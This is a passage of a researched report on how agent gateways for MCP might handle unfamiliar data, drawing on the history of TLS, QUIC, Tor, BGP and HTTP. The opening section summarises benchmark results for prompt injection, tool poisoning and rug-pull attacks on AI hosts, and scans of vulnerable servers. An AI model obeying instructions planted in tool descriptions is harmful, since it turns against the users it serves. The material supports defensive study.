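In *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, written in May for the security company Backslash, Pik (2026) made the stronger prediction that weaknesses in MCP Apps would be invisible to gateways and other network tools. This is slightly overstated, because a gateway that reads message bodies can receive the page's code and search it for known problems. However, it can't monitor what the page does once the client has opened it.

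Kale repeated the warning about MCP Apps in September, after the revision's release, and noted that MCP's four main SDKs had supported the new version within a day. Kale's article cites both Backslash and Akamai, so it doesn't independently confirm the warning. It shows that the features are in use but doesn't report an attack through them.

### Tests of tool poisoning

Researchers have much stronger evidence for tool poisoning, which they have made work on real products. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from the SDK study, tested 17 kinds of attack on three MCP hosts: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor. The team built its own malicious servers and tried each attack 15 times on each host where it applied. The table shows how many attempts succeeded for four attacks that rely on misleading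 the model.

| Location of the malicious instructions | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt itself (prompt injection) | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Outside data that the model reads (indirect prompt injection) | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| A tool's description (tool poisoning) | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| A tool that changes after approval (rug pull) | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

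Claude Desktop refused every direct prompt injection, but every poisoned-tool attack against it succeeded. The attacks were not worded identically, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a model's resistance in one channel may not carry over to another. The zero for OpenAI in the second row is weak evidence of resistance, because the model also refused none of those attempts, and the benchmark counts such cases as technical failures.

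The team then added two published defences that inspect traffic while the agent runs. The first stopped 17.9% of attempts and the second 28.9%, averaged over 11 attack types. Tool poisoning still succeeded in 43 of 45 attempts with the first defence and in all 45 with the second. The first defence also raised the cost of a round of tests on Cursor from $0.11 to $0.46. Newer models have replaced the ones in the benchmark and may resist better, so the exact rates are out of date. The benchmark also does not measure how often real servers attempt such attacks.

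Padilla gathered candidate addresses from 11 sources, confirmed 640 working MCP servers on the public internet, and ran automated security tests on 414 of them. The tests flagged 47 servers (about 11%) for tool poisoning and 22 (about 5%) for output that could inject instructions into a model. Padilla asks readers to treat these counts as estimates because the tests' error rate is not yet known. The 414 servers may also be unrepresentative, since many of the others refused the tests or had gone offline.

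After checking the findings by hand, Padilla filed 68 vulnerability reports across all categories, 19 of which are public. One public case resembles the problem of valid but harmful text. A server inserted users' input directly into the instructions for its language model, so a user could replace those instructions. The maintainer fixed it by neutralising the characters that separate parts of the instructions.

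Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were no longer online three days later. Some may have come back at a new address with the same code. A gateway that identifies approved servers by their addresses would treat these as new, and the gateway's operator would have to review the same tool descriptions again.

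## What happened when network devices blocked unfamiliar traffic?

When browser makers began testing version 1.3 of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the web's encryption protocol, many servers and network devices rejected it, so its designers had to make it resemble version 1.2. Engineers call this ossification, when a protocol loses its ability to change because deployed devices reject anything unfamiliar.

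### Servers that rejected a version number

*Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* (Sullivan, December 2017) describes what happened from the point of view of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites. In the original design, a client's first message, the ClientHello, gave the newest version of TLS the client supported, and the server replied with the newest version both supported. In these messages, TLS 1.2 was numbered 3.3 and TLS 1.3 was to be 3.4. A server that supported only TLS 1.2 should have answered 3.4 with 3.3, and the connection should have continued.

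Some servers disconnected instead. Their developers had no reason to notice the fault, because no client sent a higher version number until a new version came out.

The same fault had already caused trouble during the introduction of TLS 1.2. Most browser makers chose to retry each failed connection with an older version rather than break the affected websites or wait for repairs. But a browser can't tell a faulty server from an attacker who interrupts the connection, so an attacker could push both sides back to SSL 3, the predecessor of TLS. In October 2014, Bodo Möller published POODLE, a flaw in SSL 3 that let such an attacker read encrypted information. Firefox dropped the retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016.

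The designers of TLS 1.3 assumed that server operators had fixed their software by then. In the 2016 slides *TLS1.3*, Sullivan reported that version number 3.4 broke more than 2% of servers, and the later article gives a failure rate of over 3% in many scans. Browser makers did not want to bring back the insecure retries. David Benjamin, who works on Chrome, proposed leaving the old version field at 3.3 and listing the real versions in a new extension. Most old servers ignored the extension, as the protocol had always required, and continued with TLS 1.2.

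The workaround is permanent. In 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a new edition of the TLS 1.3 standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (RFC 9846). It still requires a TLS 1.3 client to put the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field, now named `legacy_version`.

### Middleboxes that rejected the handshake

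In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users. Some of these users could connect to every website with TLS 1.2 but none with TLS 1.3, which suggested a problem in the network between them and the websites. The cause was middleboxes, which are intermediaries such as firewalls and inspection proxies. TLS 1.3 had removed several fields that no longer had a purpose, but some middleboxes still required them.

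In an October 2017 mailing-list message, Eric Rescorla, editor of the TLS 1.3 standard, compared test results from three companies. Negotiating TLS 1.3 raised the failure rate by almost nothing in Facebook's tests, about 1.5 percentage points in Firefox's and about 3.4 in Chrome's. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the companies tested different populations and some measured ordinary browsing while others forced test connections. All three found that offering TLS 1.3 to a server that did not support it was generally safe. The failures began when the server accepted, because its reply then also looked unfamiliar to network devices.

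*Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) describes the best-documented test. From 27 November to 5 December 2017, an add-on made copies of Firefox's beta version fetch a small file from Gmail's servers. Each copy tried TLS 1.2, an ordinary draft of TLS 1.3, and a TLS 1.3 draft disguised as TLS 1.2. It tried each one five times in shuffled order, and one success was enough to pass, which filtered out most random network faults. The sample covered 2% of beta users with US English settings, because networks in some other places block Gmail altogether. Of 161,578 copies, 160,809 reported results.

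The table shows failure rates from this test and from Sullivan's article, with Sullivan's success rates converted to failures.

| Test | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3, ordinary | TLS 1.3, disguised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare, from February 2017 | 2.2% | 3.9% | — | Sullivan |
| Chrome to Gmail, from February 2017 | 1.7% | 7.7% | — | Sullivan |
| Firefox to Gmail, November to December 2017 | 1.58% | 2.91% | 1.63% | Rescorla |
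| Chrome, later in 2017 | 1.4% | — | 1.2% | Sullivan |

Some connections fail under any version, so the useful measure is how much more often each draft failed than TLS 1.2. In Rescorla's test, the ordinary draft's failure rate was about 1.3 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.43). The disguised draft's failure rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of TLS 1.2.

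The idea for the disguise came from Kyle Nekritz of Facebook. The client sends a session ID that serves no purpose, and both sides send a dummy message that the other must ignore. To a middlebox, the exchange resembles two programs resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 connection. This helps because TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate and, as Cloudflare explains, a resumed connection never showed the certificate in plain text either.

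The working group endorsed these changes in November 2017. The minutes (Salz, 2017, *IETF 100*) record strong consensus for them and equally strong consensus against making the disguise compulsory. According to the minutes, having browsers fall back to TLS 1.2 whenever a middlebox blocked TLS 1.3 would have weakened security, because anyone on the network could have forced the fallback. In the first half of 2018, Chrome turned on TLS 1.3 by default in version 65 and Firefox did so in version 60.

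### Faults that the disguise did not fix

Some of the remaining failures came from devices that forwarded too much. In December 2017, Chrome 63 enabled a disguised draft for 95% of the users who had installed the update. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, then named some of the faulty products, which the team had previously avoided doing. One was Cisco's Firepower, a security device with a mode that decrypts traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. In this mode, Firepower removed unfamiliar encryption methods from the ClientHello but copied unfamiliar extensions, including the one that offers TLS 1.3. The server then accepted TLS 1.3, which the device did not support, and the connection failed.

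The TLS standard requires a middlebox that decrypts traffic to act as a complete server towards the client and a complete client towards the server, and to write its own ClientHello containing only what it understands. If a middlebox instead forwards a ClientHello with parameters it does not understand, it must pass on everything that follows without modifying or processing it. The Firepower device combined parts of both approaches. A device that follows the first rule can block unknown features by leaving them out of its own ClientHello, so the endpoints agree on an older feature and the connection still works.

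A related fault weakened a protection in Chrome. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 ends up using TLS 1.2, it puts a fixed marker in a field of otherwise random bytes. A client that supports TLS 1.3 treats this marker as a sign of interference and disconnects. But some inspection proxies copied the server's random bytes instead of generating their own, so the marker reached the browser and made a legitimate proxy look like an attack.

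Benjamin (2018), in *TLS 1.3 updates from Chrome*, named Cisco and Palo Alto Networks as vendors with this bug. Google told Cisco about it in December 2017, and Cisco released a fix in August 2018. Palo Alto Networks discovered the bug in its own products later and planned fixes for the end of November. Chrome 70 therefore shipped in October with the check temporarily disabled for everyone, including people whose traffic never passed through an affected proxy. Another check in the protocol still guarded against forced downgrades, but Benjamin considered the disabled check important and urged vendors to treat the bug as a security issue.

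### GREASE

Adam Langley, a TLS engineer, compared unused parts of a protocol to a hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door. Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, describes a way to keep the hinge moving. It works as follows:

1. The standard reserves values that will never have a meaning. There are 16 for extensions, versions and several other lists, spread out in the pattern 0x0A0A, 0x1A1A and so on up to 0xFAFA.
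2. A client picks one or more at random and adds them to its real offers. A dummy extension can have any length and contents.
3. A correct server ignores the dummies, as it must ignore any unknown value, and chooses from the real offers.
4. A faulty server fails to connect. If a popular browser sends dummies, the server's developers find the fault in testing, before the software has spread.
5. If a server selects a dummy, the client ends the connection.

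A server must not treat the reserved values as a special case, because it would then pass the test but still reject real new features. The wide spacing and random choice of values discourage this. However, if a client changes the position of the dummies on every connection, an automatic retry may succeed and hide the fault, so Benjamin suggests keeping the positions fixed for a period, such as one software release. Clients should also not retry without the dummies, because the faulty server would then appear to work.

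GREASE can reveal that a server rejects unknown values in general, but it can miss a problem with one particular value. Some Canon printers contained an old encryption library that used extension number 40 for an experiment. TLS 1.3 had assigned the same number to an extension it needs for exchanging keys, so the printers' web pages stopped working in Chrome 63. GREASE had missed the conflict because its dummy values never included 40.

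GREASE also can't test what happens after a server accepts something new, because servers aren't allowed to accept its dummy values. This limit matters because many middleboxes tolerated the offer of TLS 1.3 but failed on the reply. Sullivan points out that GREASE targets servers, though a middlebox that rejects unknown values in the ClientHello would presumably fail the test too.

*Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) describes further limits. Dummy values suit a design in which one side sends a list and the other picks from it, but they do not work for the old form of version negotiation, in which the client sends only its highest version number. Someone also has to tolerate the failed connections and report them. Thomson and Pauly consider the method effective in some cases with TLS but unproven more generally.

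### Extension points survive through use

Thomson and Pauly mainly argue that changing a protocol regularly is almost the only way to keep it changeable. Careful design and a written must-ignore rule are not enough, because developers can implement an unused mechanism incorrectly without anything breaking. Frequent change exposes these mistakes while few people depend on the faulty software.

Email is their example of success. Email software needs header fields for even basic delivery, and people keep inventing new ones, so a program that failed on unknown fields would break almost immediately and its developers would fix it.

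The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up internet phone calls, uses the same kind of header fields with a different result. Many SIP networks have intermediaries that act as an endpoint on both sides of each call. These generally do not ignore unknown fields, so new fields don't reliably reach the other end. According to Thomson and Pauly, calls don't necessarily break, but new features are unavailable until someone updates the intermediary.

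Restoring an extension mechanism that some systems reject is possible but difficult. When some servers of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, rejected an extension mechanism called EDNS, developers made other software retry without it, which kept the faulty servers in use for years. In 2019, software makers and operators removed the workaround on a coordinated "flag day", and a small number of servers became unreachable for most clients.

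Thomson and Pauly selected these case histories, so we can't tell from them how much of email's flexibility comes from frequent use and how much from other features of its design. The history of TLS supports their argument fairly well, though. New versions were rare, and the version field failed twice, while the extension list, which was also used for smaller changes, mostly kept working.

### QUIC and encryption

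QUIC, a newer transport protocol first developed by Google, encrypts most of its control information, which leaves middleboxes much less to misinterpret. HTTP/3, the latest version of HTTP, runs on QUIC. Earlier versions ran on TCP, whose control information travels unencrypted even when the web page itself is encrypted. QUIC's designers encrypted this information for privacy and to protect the protocol's ability to change. Thomson and Pauly describe the encryption as a way to limit how many parties can affect whether a new feature works. A middlebox can't reject an unfamiliar field that it can't read, and integrity protection prevents it from altering the fields it can read.

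Firewalls could read less of QUIC traffic than of TCP traffic. *A QUIC(K) Way Through Your Firewall?* (2021) explains that a firewall can follow a TCP connection by reading visible flags that mark its start, direction and end. It can then admit replies to connections that someone inside the network opened and refuse the rest. QUIC encrypts the equivalent fields, and many firewalls did not examine the few fields it leaves visible.

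Network operators also used TCP's visible acknowledgements to measure delay and find faults. The IETF argued at length over how much of this visibility to restore in QUIC, and CircleID's *Just One Bit* (2018) describes a large-scale discussion about a single bit. QUIC's packets now include this "spin bit", which lets an observer estimate the round-trip time. The IETF's *Manageability of the QUIC Transport Protocol* (2022), written as a "user's manual" for operators and equipment vendors, lists what else they can still see, such as the version number at the start of a connection. It tells them to expect unknown versions from experiments, future standards and greasing.

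### Active maintenance instead of tolerance

Thomson and Schinazi distinguish a must-ignore rule from the robustness principle, the old advice to be liberal in what one accepts. If a specification defines how to handle an unknown extension, the extension is "entirely expected", and a receiver that ignores it is following the specification. They criticize accepting input that breaks a rule or that the specification has no rule for.

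They argue that this kind of tolerance makes a protocol harder to change. When one program sends something slightly wrong and others accept it, more programs come to depend on the error, until every new implementation has to reproduce it. Intolerance can become entrenched too. Some widely used TLS servers disconnected if a ClientHello ended with an empty extension, although the standard allowed it, so client developers had to learn of the bug and always put a non-empty extension last.

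As a remedy, Thomson and Schinazi propose active maintenance, in which the people who write, implement and deploy a protocol keep correcting the specification and the software. A receiver should reject faulty input with an explicit error that helps the sender's developer find the mistake. This works only if enough receivers are strict that a faulty new implementation soon encounters one, and if the specification supports rejecting the input. Otherwise, developers will write workarounds or split into incompatible groups.

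The Internet Architecture Board's document on the robustness principle accepts parts of the principle as necessary, since software must survive deliberate attacks and defects in other programs. It also accepts tolerance early in a system's life, when an imperfect protocol in use is worth more than a perfect one on paper, but warns that quirks in early software can last. Temporary workarounds may be unavoidable where updates are slow, and the document's advice does not apply where updates are impossible. The Board did not approve the document unanimously, because some people in the IETF doubted that it applied as broadly as it suggests.

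### The case for blocking

Many of the middleboxes were there to block traffic, though the engineers who changed TLS had good reason to regard them as faulty. TechTarget's *How are middleboxes affecting the TLS 1.3 release date?* describes them as security appliances that examine traffic entering or leaving an organisation. *Can I haz TLS 1.3 ?* (Böck, 2017) quotes a message in which the developer Rich Salz wrote that they "fail closed", blocking a connection they don't understand instead of assuming it is safe. A firewall that does this follows the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975.

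Operators had a practical reason for this default, because new features bring new bugs and attackers look for them. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug let attackers read the memory of many web servers through TLS's heartbeat extension, which few websites needed. An operator whose firewall refused heartbeat messages would have lost little and protected any vulnerable server behind it. Some operators also have to inspect traffic. Banks may have to monitor their staff's communications, and Sullivan mentions internet providers that read the visible hostname in a TLS connection to block banned websites.

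The published measurements provide little evidence of how much blocking improved security. Browser makers counted connections that failed because a device was too strict, but not attacks that a strict device stopped, which they could hardly have detected from inside a browser. Thomson and Pauly exclude deliberate blocking from their analysis. The TLS record is therefore good evidence of the disruption blocking causes, but weak evidence about whether the benefits justify it.

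Most of this blocking was accidental. According to Sullivan, developers of network devices often tested against the traffic they saw and assumed that anything that had never changed would stay the same. Few of them had decided that TLS 1.3 was dangerous. An operator who chooses default-deny and returns a clear error comes closer to what Thomson and Schinazi recommend, if the protocol's specification allows the refusal.

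### How far the comparison holds for agent gateways

An agent gateway seems different from a forgotten box in somebody else's network because its owner chose to install it and can update it, but this helps only if the vendor has released an update or the owner can write the missing rule. Companies had also bought and installed many of the TLS inspection devices themselves, and they still had to wait for their vendors. MuleSoft's customers had to wait too when its gateway rejected valid MCP methods.

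The larger difference is who is affected when a device blocks something new. A browser maker has to serve people on every network, so a fault that affected one or two users in a hundred delayed TLS 1.3 for all of them. If one company's gateway blocks a new MCP field, only the people and agents behind that gateway lose the feature, and they can complain to the person who runs it. The protocol would ossify only if many gateways or a few popular products had the same fault. Developers of clients and servers might then avoid new features or add workarounds for everyone.

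This could already happen in MCP. A gateway's generic error page can make a client fall back to the old protocol, much as failed connections once made browsers retry with older versions of TLS. Two up-to-date programs may then end up using a version with fewer protections.

QUIC's remedy, encryption, is mostly unavailable to designers of agent protocols. A gateway that inspects messages must be placed where it can read them, and its owner usually also controls the client or the server. Encrypting a field end to end would hide its contents from the gateway, but the owner could still block the whole message.

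Passing unknown content is also riskier for an agent gateway than it was for most TLS middleboxes. The fields that broke TLS 1.3 connections held version numbers, session IDs and keys, which a server either understood or ignored. An unknown field in an agent message may contain text that a language model acts on. The low failure rates of disguised TLS 1.3 are therefore not evidence that an agent gateway can safely pass unknown fields.

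SIP is probably a closer precedent than TLS, because its intermediaries also act as endpoints on both sides and often block fields they don't recognize. SIP has kept gaining features, but more slowly than email. In an agent gateway, default-deny would similarly delay each new feature until somebody updates the rules.

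## What happened when networks and browsers ignored or forwarded unfamiliar data?

Most of the trouble with TLS came from devices that blocked too much. Software that tolerates unfamiliar data has failed in other ways, by discarding it silently, forwarding it unread or guessing what it means. The main cases involve the anonymity network Tor, the system that routes traffic between the internet's networks, chains of web servers, and browsers.

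### Tor and the silently discarded message

Tor hides who is communicating with whom by sending traffic through a chain of volunteer-run servers called relays. The first relay, called the guard, sees the user's address but not the destination, while the last relay sees the destination but not the user. An attacker who runs both can try to match the traffic at the two ends. Tor's designers did not aim to prevent such matching completely, but its developers try to make it difficult.

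The volunteers who run Tor's relays upgrade at different times, so Tor's software has ignored messages it doesn't understand since its earliest version. A client that receives one drops it and keeps the circuit (the chain of relays) open. *Dropping on the Edge* (Rochet and Pereira, 2018) showed that this tolerance weakens anonymity. A dropped message doesn't affect the client, but the relays that carried it could observe its timing, even though they couldn't read its contents. A malicious last relay can therefore mark a connection with extra messages that the client will discard, and a malicious guard (the first relay) can look for the mark.

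The researchers tested this "dropmark" attack in a simulator with 50 relays, 450 web clients and about the same load as the real network. The guards failed to detect the mark on 41 of 29,322 marked circuits and wrongly detected one on 9 of 26,245 unmarked circuits. The attack did not slow the user's traffic, and it worked even if the user transferred almost no data. The real Tor network is much larger and less orderly than the simulation, so the error rates there could differ.

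A second attack targeted onion services, which are websites that use Tor to hide their location. The attacker flooded a service with messages it would discard, which raised the traffic through the service's guard. Relays published their traffic statistics, so anyone could see the rise. Rochet and Pereira tested this on the live network, but only against their own service and through a relay they ran. The relay's traffic rose from an average of about 300 kilobytes per second to 964. From a month of public records, they estimated that an attacker could usually identify a guard within a few days. Identifying the guard would narrow the search for the service considerably, though it would not reveal the service's location.

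Both experiments used a padding message that Tor's software recognises and drops on purpose. Tor would also have dropped a message of an unknown type, but it would have logged a warning. The experiments therefore show that silent discarding leaks information, and unknown types are only one way to trigger it. An earlier attack on real Tor users also relied on a familiar message type, sent in a direction it should never travel, which clients dropped without investigating.

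Rochet and Pereira found no good fix for the dropmark attack. Logging every discarded message would not help much, because two minutes of ordinary browsing on three websites produced hundreds of such entries. Closing the circuit after any unexpected message would stop the attack but break forward-compatibility.

Browsers often close a connection while a website is still sending, and the Tor client then discarded whatever arrived late. The Tor Project ticket *Track half-closed stream IDs* explains that the client couldn't distinguish this late data from traffic an attacker had injected. Tor's developers therefore wanted to start by having the client keep track of half-closed connections.

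*A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* (Perry, 2023) listed dropped messages among the protocol's reliable covert channels. A companion draft proposal, *Client-Side Command Acceptance Validation* (Perry, 2023), would let a relay send a client only messages that the specification allows and that the two have negotiated. If anything else arrived, the client would have to close the circuit instead of tolerating it. *Proposal #349* (Perry, 2024), which announced the draft in March 2024, described dropped messages as one of three classes of "highly severe" side channels in Tor.

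The proposal covers Arti, Tor's newer client software, but not the older version written in C. Arti already closes the circuit when it receives an unknown command. The proposal adds rules for known commands that arrive at the wrong time or more than once, because these matter as much for this attack as unknown ones. It doesn't change how relays behave, because Perry sees no information leak from extra messages on the relay side.

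Strictness has a drawback here too. A malicious relay could deliberately send forbidden messages to make a client build one circuit after another, so the draft has clients limit their retries. Tor can still add new message types, because a client that supports one can negotiate it first.

### BGP and the attribute that nobody checked

The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach. Routers exchange these announcements, called routes, over long-lived sessions with their neighbours. Each route has attributes, such as the list of networks it has passed through.

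BGP lets the designers of an optional attribute choose what happens at routers that don't recognise it. *BGP Attribute Escape* (Haas, 2026) explains that a router must quietly drop an unknown attribute marked "non-transitive". If the attribute is marked "transitive", the router usually forwards it and sets a flag to record that some router on the path did not recognise it. In practice, routers that recognise the attribute process it the same way whether or not the flag is set.

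Forwarding unfamiliar data has helped BGP to grow. When the internet began to run out of short identification numbers for networks, upgraded routers could exchange longer ones through neighbours that had not been upgraded. But a router can't check an attribute it doesn't recognise, so it may forward a malformed one. Under BGP's original error rule, a router that detected a malformed attribute had to end the session with the neighbour that sent it. Both sides lost every route they had exchanged over that session, including the valid ones.

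*Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages* (Chen, Scudder and colleagues, 2015) describes how one faulty attribute can end many sessions at once, far from the source of the fault. Routers that don't recognise the attribute forward it unchecked, each to several neighbours. When a router that does check the attribute receives a copy, it disconnects the neighbour that forwarded it, even though that neighbour may have done nothing wrong.

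#### The experiment of August 2010

Duke University researchers were developing a more secure version of BGP that would carry certificates in a transitive attribute. They asked the RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions, to announce a route with such an attribute. Romijn reports in *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment* that nobody had ever sent this attribute over the internet, but that it complied with the BGP specification. Before sending the announcement, the RIPE NCC passed it through a second copy of its routing software to catch any protocol violations.

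The announcement began at 08:41 UTC on 27 August 2010 and ended as planned at 09:08. A bug made some Cisco routers corrupt the attribute as they forwarded it. Neighbouring routers detected the corruption and ended their sessions with them.

The RIPE NCC's monitoring system recorded up to 20 times the usual number of routing changes. At the peak, 1.4% of the internet's address blocks were unstable, compared with less than 0.1% normally, and Romijn estimates that the experiment made an additional 0.5% completely unreachable for a time. The disruption lasted about half an hour and did not affect any of the root servers, on which the internet's naming system depends. Cisco published a security advisory the same day, and the RIPE NCC promised in *Experimental RIS Announcements* (2010) to announce any similar experiments in advance.

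The second copy of the software could not have caught this fault, because the message was valid when it left. A strict filter near the source would have prevented the outage, but it would also have stopped the researchers from testing a security improvement.

#### Smaller penalties for errors

In 2015, the IETF approved new error rules for BGP as RFC 7606, the document by Chen and colleagues. Routers still forward unknown transitive attributes, but a malformed attribute now usually has a smaller effect. RFC 7606 distinguishes four responses, from strongest to weakest:

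- **Session reset:** the router ends the session, as before.
- **Disabling an address family:** the router ignores all later routes of one kind, such as those for a particular type of address, but keeps the session.
- **Treat-as-withdraw:** the router acts as if the neighbour had withdrawn the routes in the faulty message, and keeps all the others.
- **Attribute discard:** the router removes the faulty attribute and processes the rest of the message.

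The document generally recommends treat-as-withdraw. It allows attribute discard only if the attribute does not affect which routes a router selects or installs. If an attribute might do so, designers should presume that discarding it is unsafe unless careful analysis proves otherwise. The same reasoning applies to a gateway that strips the field marking a payment as simulated.

Treat-as-withdraw can cut off the destinations in the faulty message, and inside a single network it can create routing loops. Chen and colleagues expected loops to be rare and considered them less serious than resets. They also warned against ignoring a faulty message altogether, because the router would then keep using an older route that may no longer be valid. Routers must be able to log the full message so someone can find the cause.

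Some errors still lead to a reset. If a router can't work out which addresses a message covers, it doesn't know which routes to withdraw. The draft *NLRI Error handling* (Decraene and Scudder, 2025) deals with this problem.

#### The incidents of 2023

On 2 June 2023, routes from Brazil carrying attribute number 28 caused session resets on some Juniper routers. Aben's *Unknown Attribute 28* reports 417 messages with the attribute over about three hours, at 82 of the 1,527 sessions that the RIPE NCC used to monitor routing. One large content network reported a very visible effect, but Aben found no unusual pattern in the traffic graphs of internet exchanges and other sites, so the effect on the wider internet may have been barely noticeable.

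Heitz (2023) pointed out on a network operators' mailing list, in *JunOS/FRR/Nokia et al BGP critical issue*, that the attribute was well formed but deprecated, not corrupt as early accounts had described it. Chen and colleagues had listed it as deprecated in 2015, although APNIC's *Notes from NANOG 89* (2023) describes it as still on its way into the standard. The Juniper routers had apparently rejected valid data from an abandoned feature, while routers that did not recognize the feature forwarded the data without trouble. Unfamiliar data can therefore come from old software as well as new.

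The incident led a network engineer who writes as benjojo to test routing software from several suppliers. benjojo (2023), in *Grave flaws in BGP Error handling*, placed an ordinary router between the test program and each product, so that only faults capable of spreading through other routers would show up. The tests, which ran on isolated equipment, found such faults in five products, eight years after RFC 7606:

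- Juniper and Nokia had settings that prevented the resets, but customers had to turn them on.
- FRR and OpenBGPD, two open-source programs, had adopted the new error handling but still mishandled one attribute each. OpenBGPD's developers fixed theirs very quickly, and FRR's did so after the article came out.
- Extreme Networks declined to fix its product in the near future. It argued that customers who had not required RFC 7606 had made that choice knowingly.

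A better error rule thus protected only the networks whose supplier had implemented it correctly and whose staff had switched it on.

#### Routers that protected only themselves

The problem returned on 20 May 2025, when a corrupt attribute meant for use inside a single network leaked onto the wider internet. *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (benjojo, 2025) reports that most routing software filtered it out. Juniper routers kept their own sessions open but passed the attribute on, and Arista routers that received it ended their sessions. About 100 networks had problems. Juniper's error tolerance protected its own routers but moved the damage to their neighbours, which were often the operator's paying customers.

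Internet exchanges, where many networks connect in one place, spread the attribute further. Many exchanges run route servers, which pass each member's routes to the others. The servers' software did not support the attribute and so did not filter it.

Route servers caused similar trouble that October. According to the Internet Association of Australia's *[OUTAGE] NSW-IX* (2025), servers at three Australian exchanges forwarded a 1,024-byte attribute that should have been four bytes long, and members' routers ended their sessions. INEX (2025), an Irish internet exchange, traced a similar fault later that month to BIRD, a widely used routing program, which had rebuilt the attribute list incorrectly before forwarding it. Routers that followed RFC 7606 withdrew only the affected route, while some older ones dropped the session.

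In both the INEX case and the 2010 experiment, an intermediary damaged data it was only supposed to forward. Any agent gateway that decodes and re-encodes messages runs the same risk, even if its policy is to pass unknown fields unchanged.

#### Why BGP operators do not simply block

Haas uses the term "attribute escape" for the other harms of forwarding. An attribute meant for one network can reach another, where it may reveal sensitive information or cause routers to send traffic the wrong way. Some routers act on such attributes even though no one configured them to.

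Permit lists are the obvious remedy, though Haas warns that large ones are a heavy burden to maintain and undermine the feature that has let BGP grow. Aggressive filtering could, for example, keep extensions such as RFC 9234 from spreading, which helps prevent networks from passing routes to the wrong neighbours. Permit lists may suit narrower settings. A customer of a private network could use one to protect itself from the provider's internal attributes, but would then have to coordinate with the provider to use a new feature.

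### HTTP request smuggling and the disagreement between two servers

A website's front-end proxy often sends many users' requests to the server behind it over one connection, so the two must agree on where each request ends. HTTP/1.1 has two ways to mark the end of a request's body. The `Content-Length` header gives the body's size in bytes. The `Transfer-Encoding: chunked` header means that the body arrives in pieces, each preceded by its length, and ends with an empty piece.

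If a request contains both a Content-Length and a Transfer-Encoding header, or two Content-Length headers with different values, the proxy may follow one while the server follows the other. The server may then treat the end of one request's body as the start of a new request, which the proxy never checked because it saw only the body of a request it had already approved. The server may also attach the leftover data to the next user's request. Researchers at the security company Watchfire described this as HTTP request smuggling in 2005.

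Even if a proxy applies a good security policy to every request it sees, a server that divides the same bytes into different requests can process requests the proxy never checked. A mismatch between the headers and body of an MCP message creates the same problem.

Forward-compatibility caused part of the disagreement. `Transfer-Encoding` was new in HTTP/1.1, and a program that knew only HTTP/1.0 would ignore it like any other unfamiliar header. Ignoring most headers is harmless, but `Transfer-Encoding` determines where the message ends, so a program that ignores it can misread everything that follows. Lenient parsing caused other disagreements, because one program might accept a slightly misspelled header that another ignored.

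The IETF tightened the rules in stages. The 1999 edition of the HTTP/1.1 standard required recipients to ignore `Content-Length` when a message also had `Transfer-Encoding`. That would have been enough if every program had recognised both headers and followed the rule. The 2014 edition advised recipients to treat the combination as an error, and required programs to remove `Content-Length` before forwarding such a message. It also required servers to reject requests with conflicting lengths, or with a space between a header's name and its colon.

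Under the 2022 edition, a server may reject a request that has both headers or process it according to `Transfer-Encoding` alone. Either way, it must close the connection after it responds. This limits the damage if the proxy read the request differently, because leftover data can't be joined to a later request on that connection.

In 2019, James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger showed that many prominent websites were still vulnerable despite the stricter rules. HTTP/2, the next major version, gives each piece of a message an explicit length in a binary format, which removes most of the ambiguity. However, many proxies translate browsers' HTTP/2 requests into HTTP/1.1 for the server behind them, which can bring the ambiguity back.

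The tighter rules apply only to the parts of a message that determine its boundaries. Proxies must still forward ordinary headers they don't recognise, so HTTP kept its main way of adding features.

### Browsers that guessed the type of a file

A web server labels each file with a content type, such as `text/plain` or `image/png`. Early servers often sent the wrong label or none at all, so browsers guessed the type from the first part of the file, a practice known as content sniffing. This made badly configured websites work, and a browser that didn't guess would have seemed broken to its users.

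Guessing also undermined the checks that websites ran on uploaded files. A site might accept and label a file as an image, but a browser might treat it as a web page because part of it resembled one. The browser would then run any script in the file with the site's authority, which could give the script access to a visitor's account. In 2009, Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song described how an author could submit a paper to an academic conference's reviewing site in a form that some browsers treated as a web page. When a reviewer opened the paper, a script in it could submit a favourable review.

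As in request smuggling, two programs read the same data differently. A stricter upload check could help only if its developers knew how every browser guessed a file's type, and browsers used different rules.

In 2009, Microsoft's Internet Explorer 8 introduced a way for sites to forbid the browser from guessing a file's type. A site sends the header `X-Content-Type-Options: nosniff`, and the browser then relies on the file's label. Current browsers also refuse to run a file as a script if it carries the header but isn't labeled as JavaScript, and they apply a similar rule to style sheets. Browser makers separately agreed on a common standard for the guessing that remains.

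`nosniff` is optional because a general ban would have broken sites that still depended on guessing. Each site can switch to the strict behaviour once its own labels are correct. But carelessly run sites, which probably need the protection most, are the least likely to enable it.

### Protections that old browsers ignored

A browser that predates `nosniff` ignores the header and keeps guessing content types. The same happens with Content Security Policy (CSP), a header that lists where a site's pages may load scripts and other material from. If an attacker inserts a script into a page, a browser that enforces a good policy will refuse to run it, but one that doesn't support CSP will skip the header, as HTTP's rules intend, and run the script.

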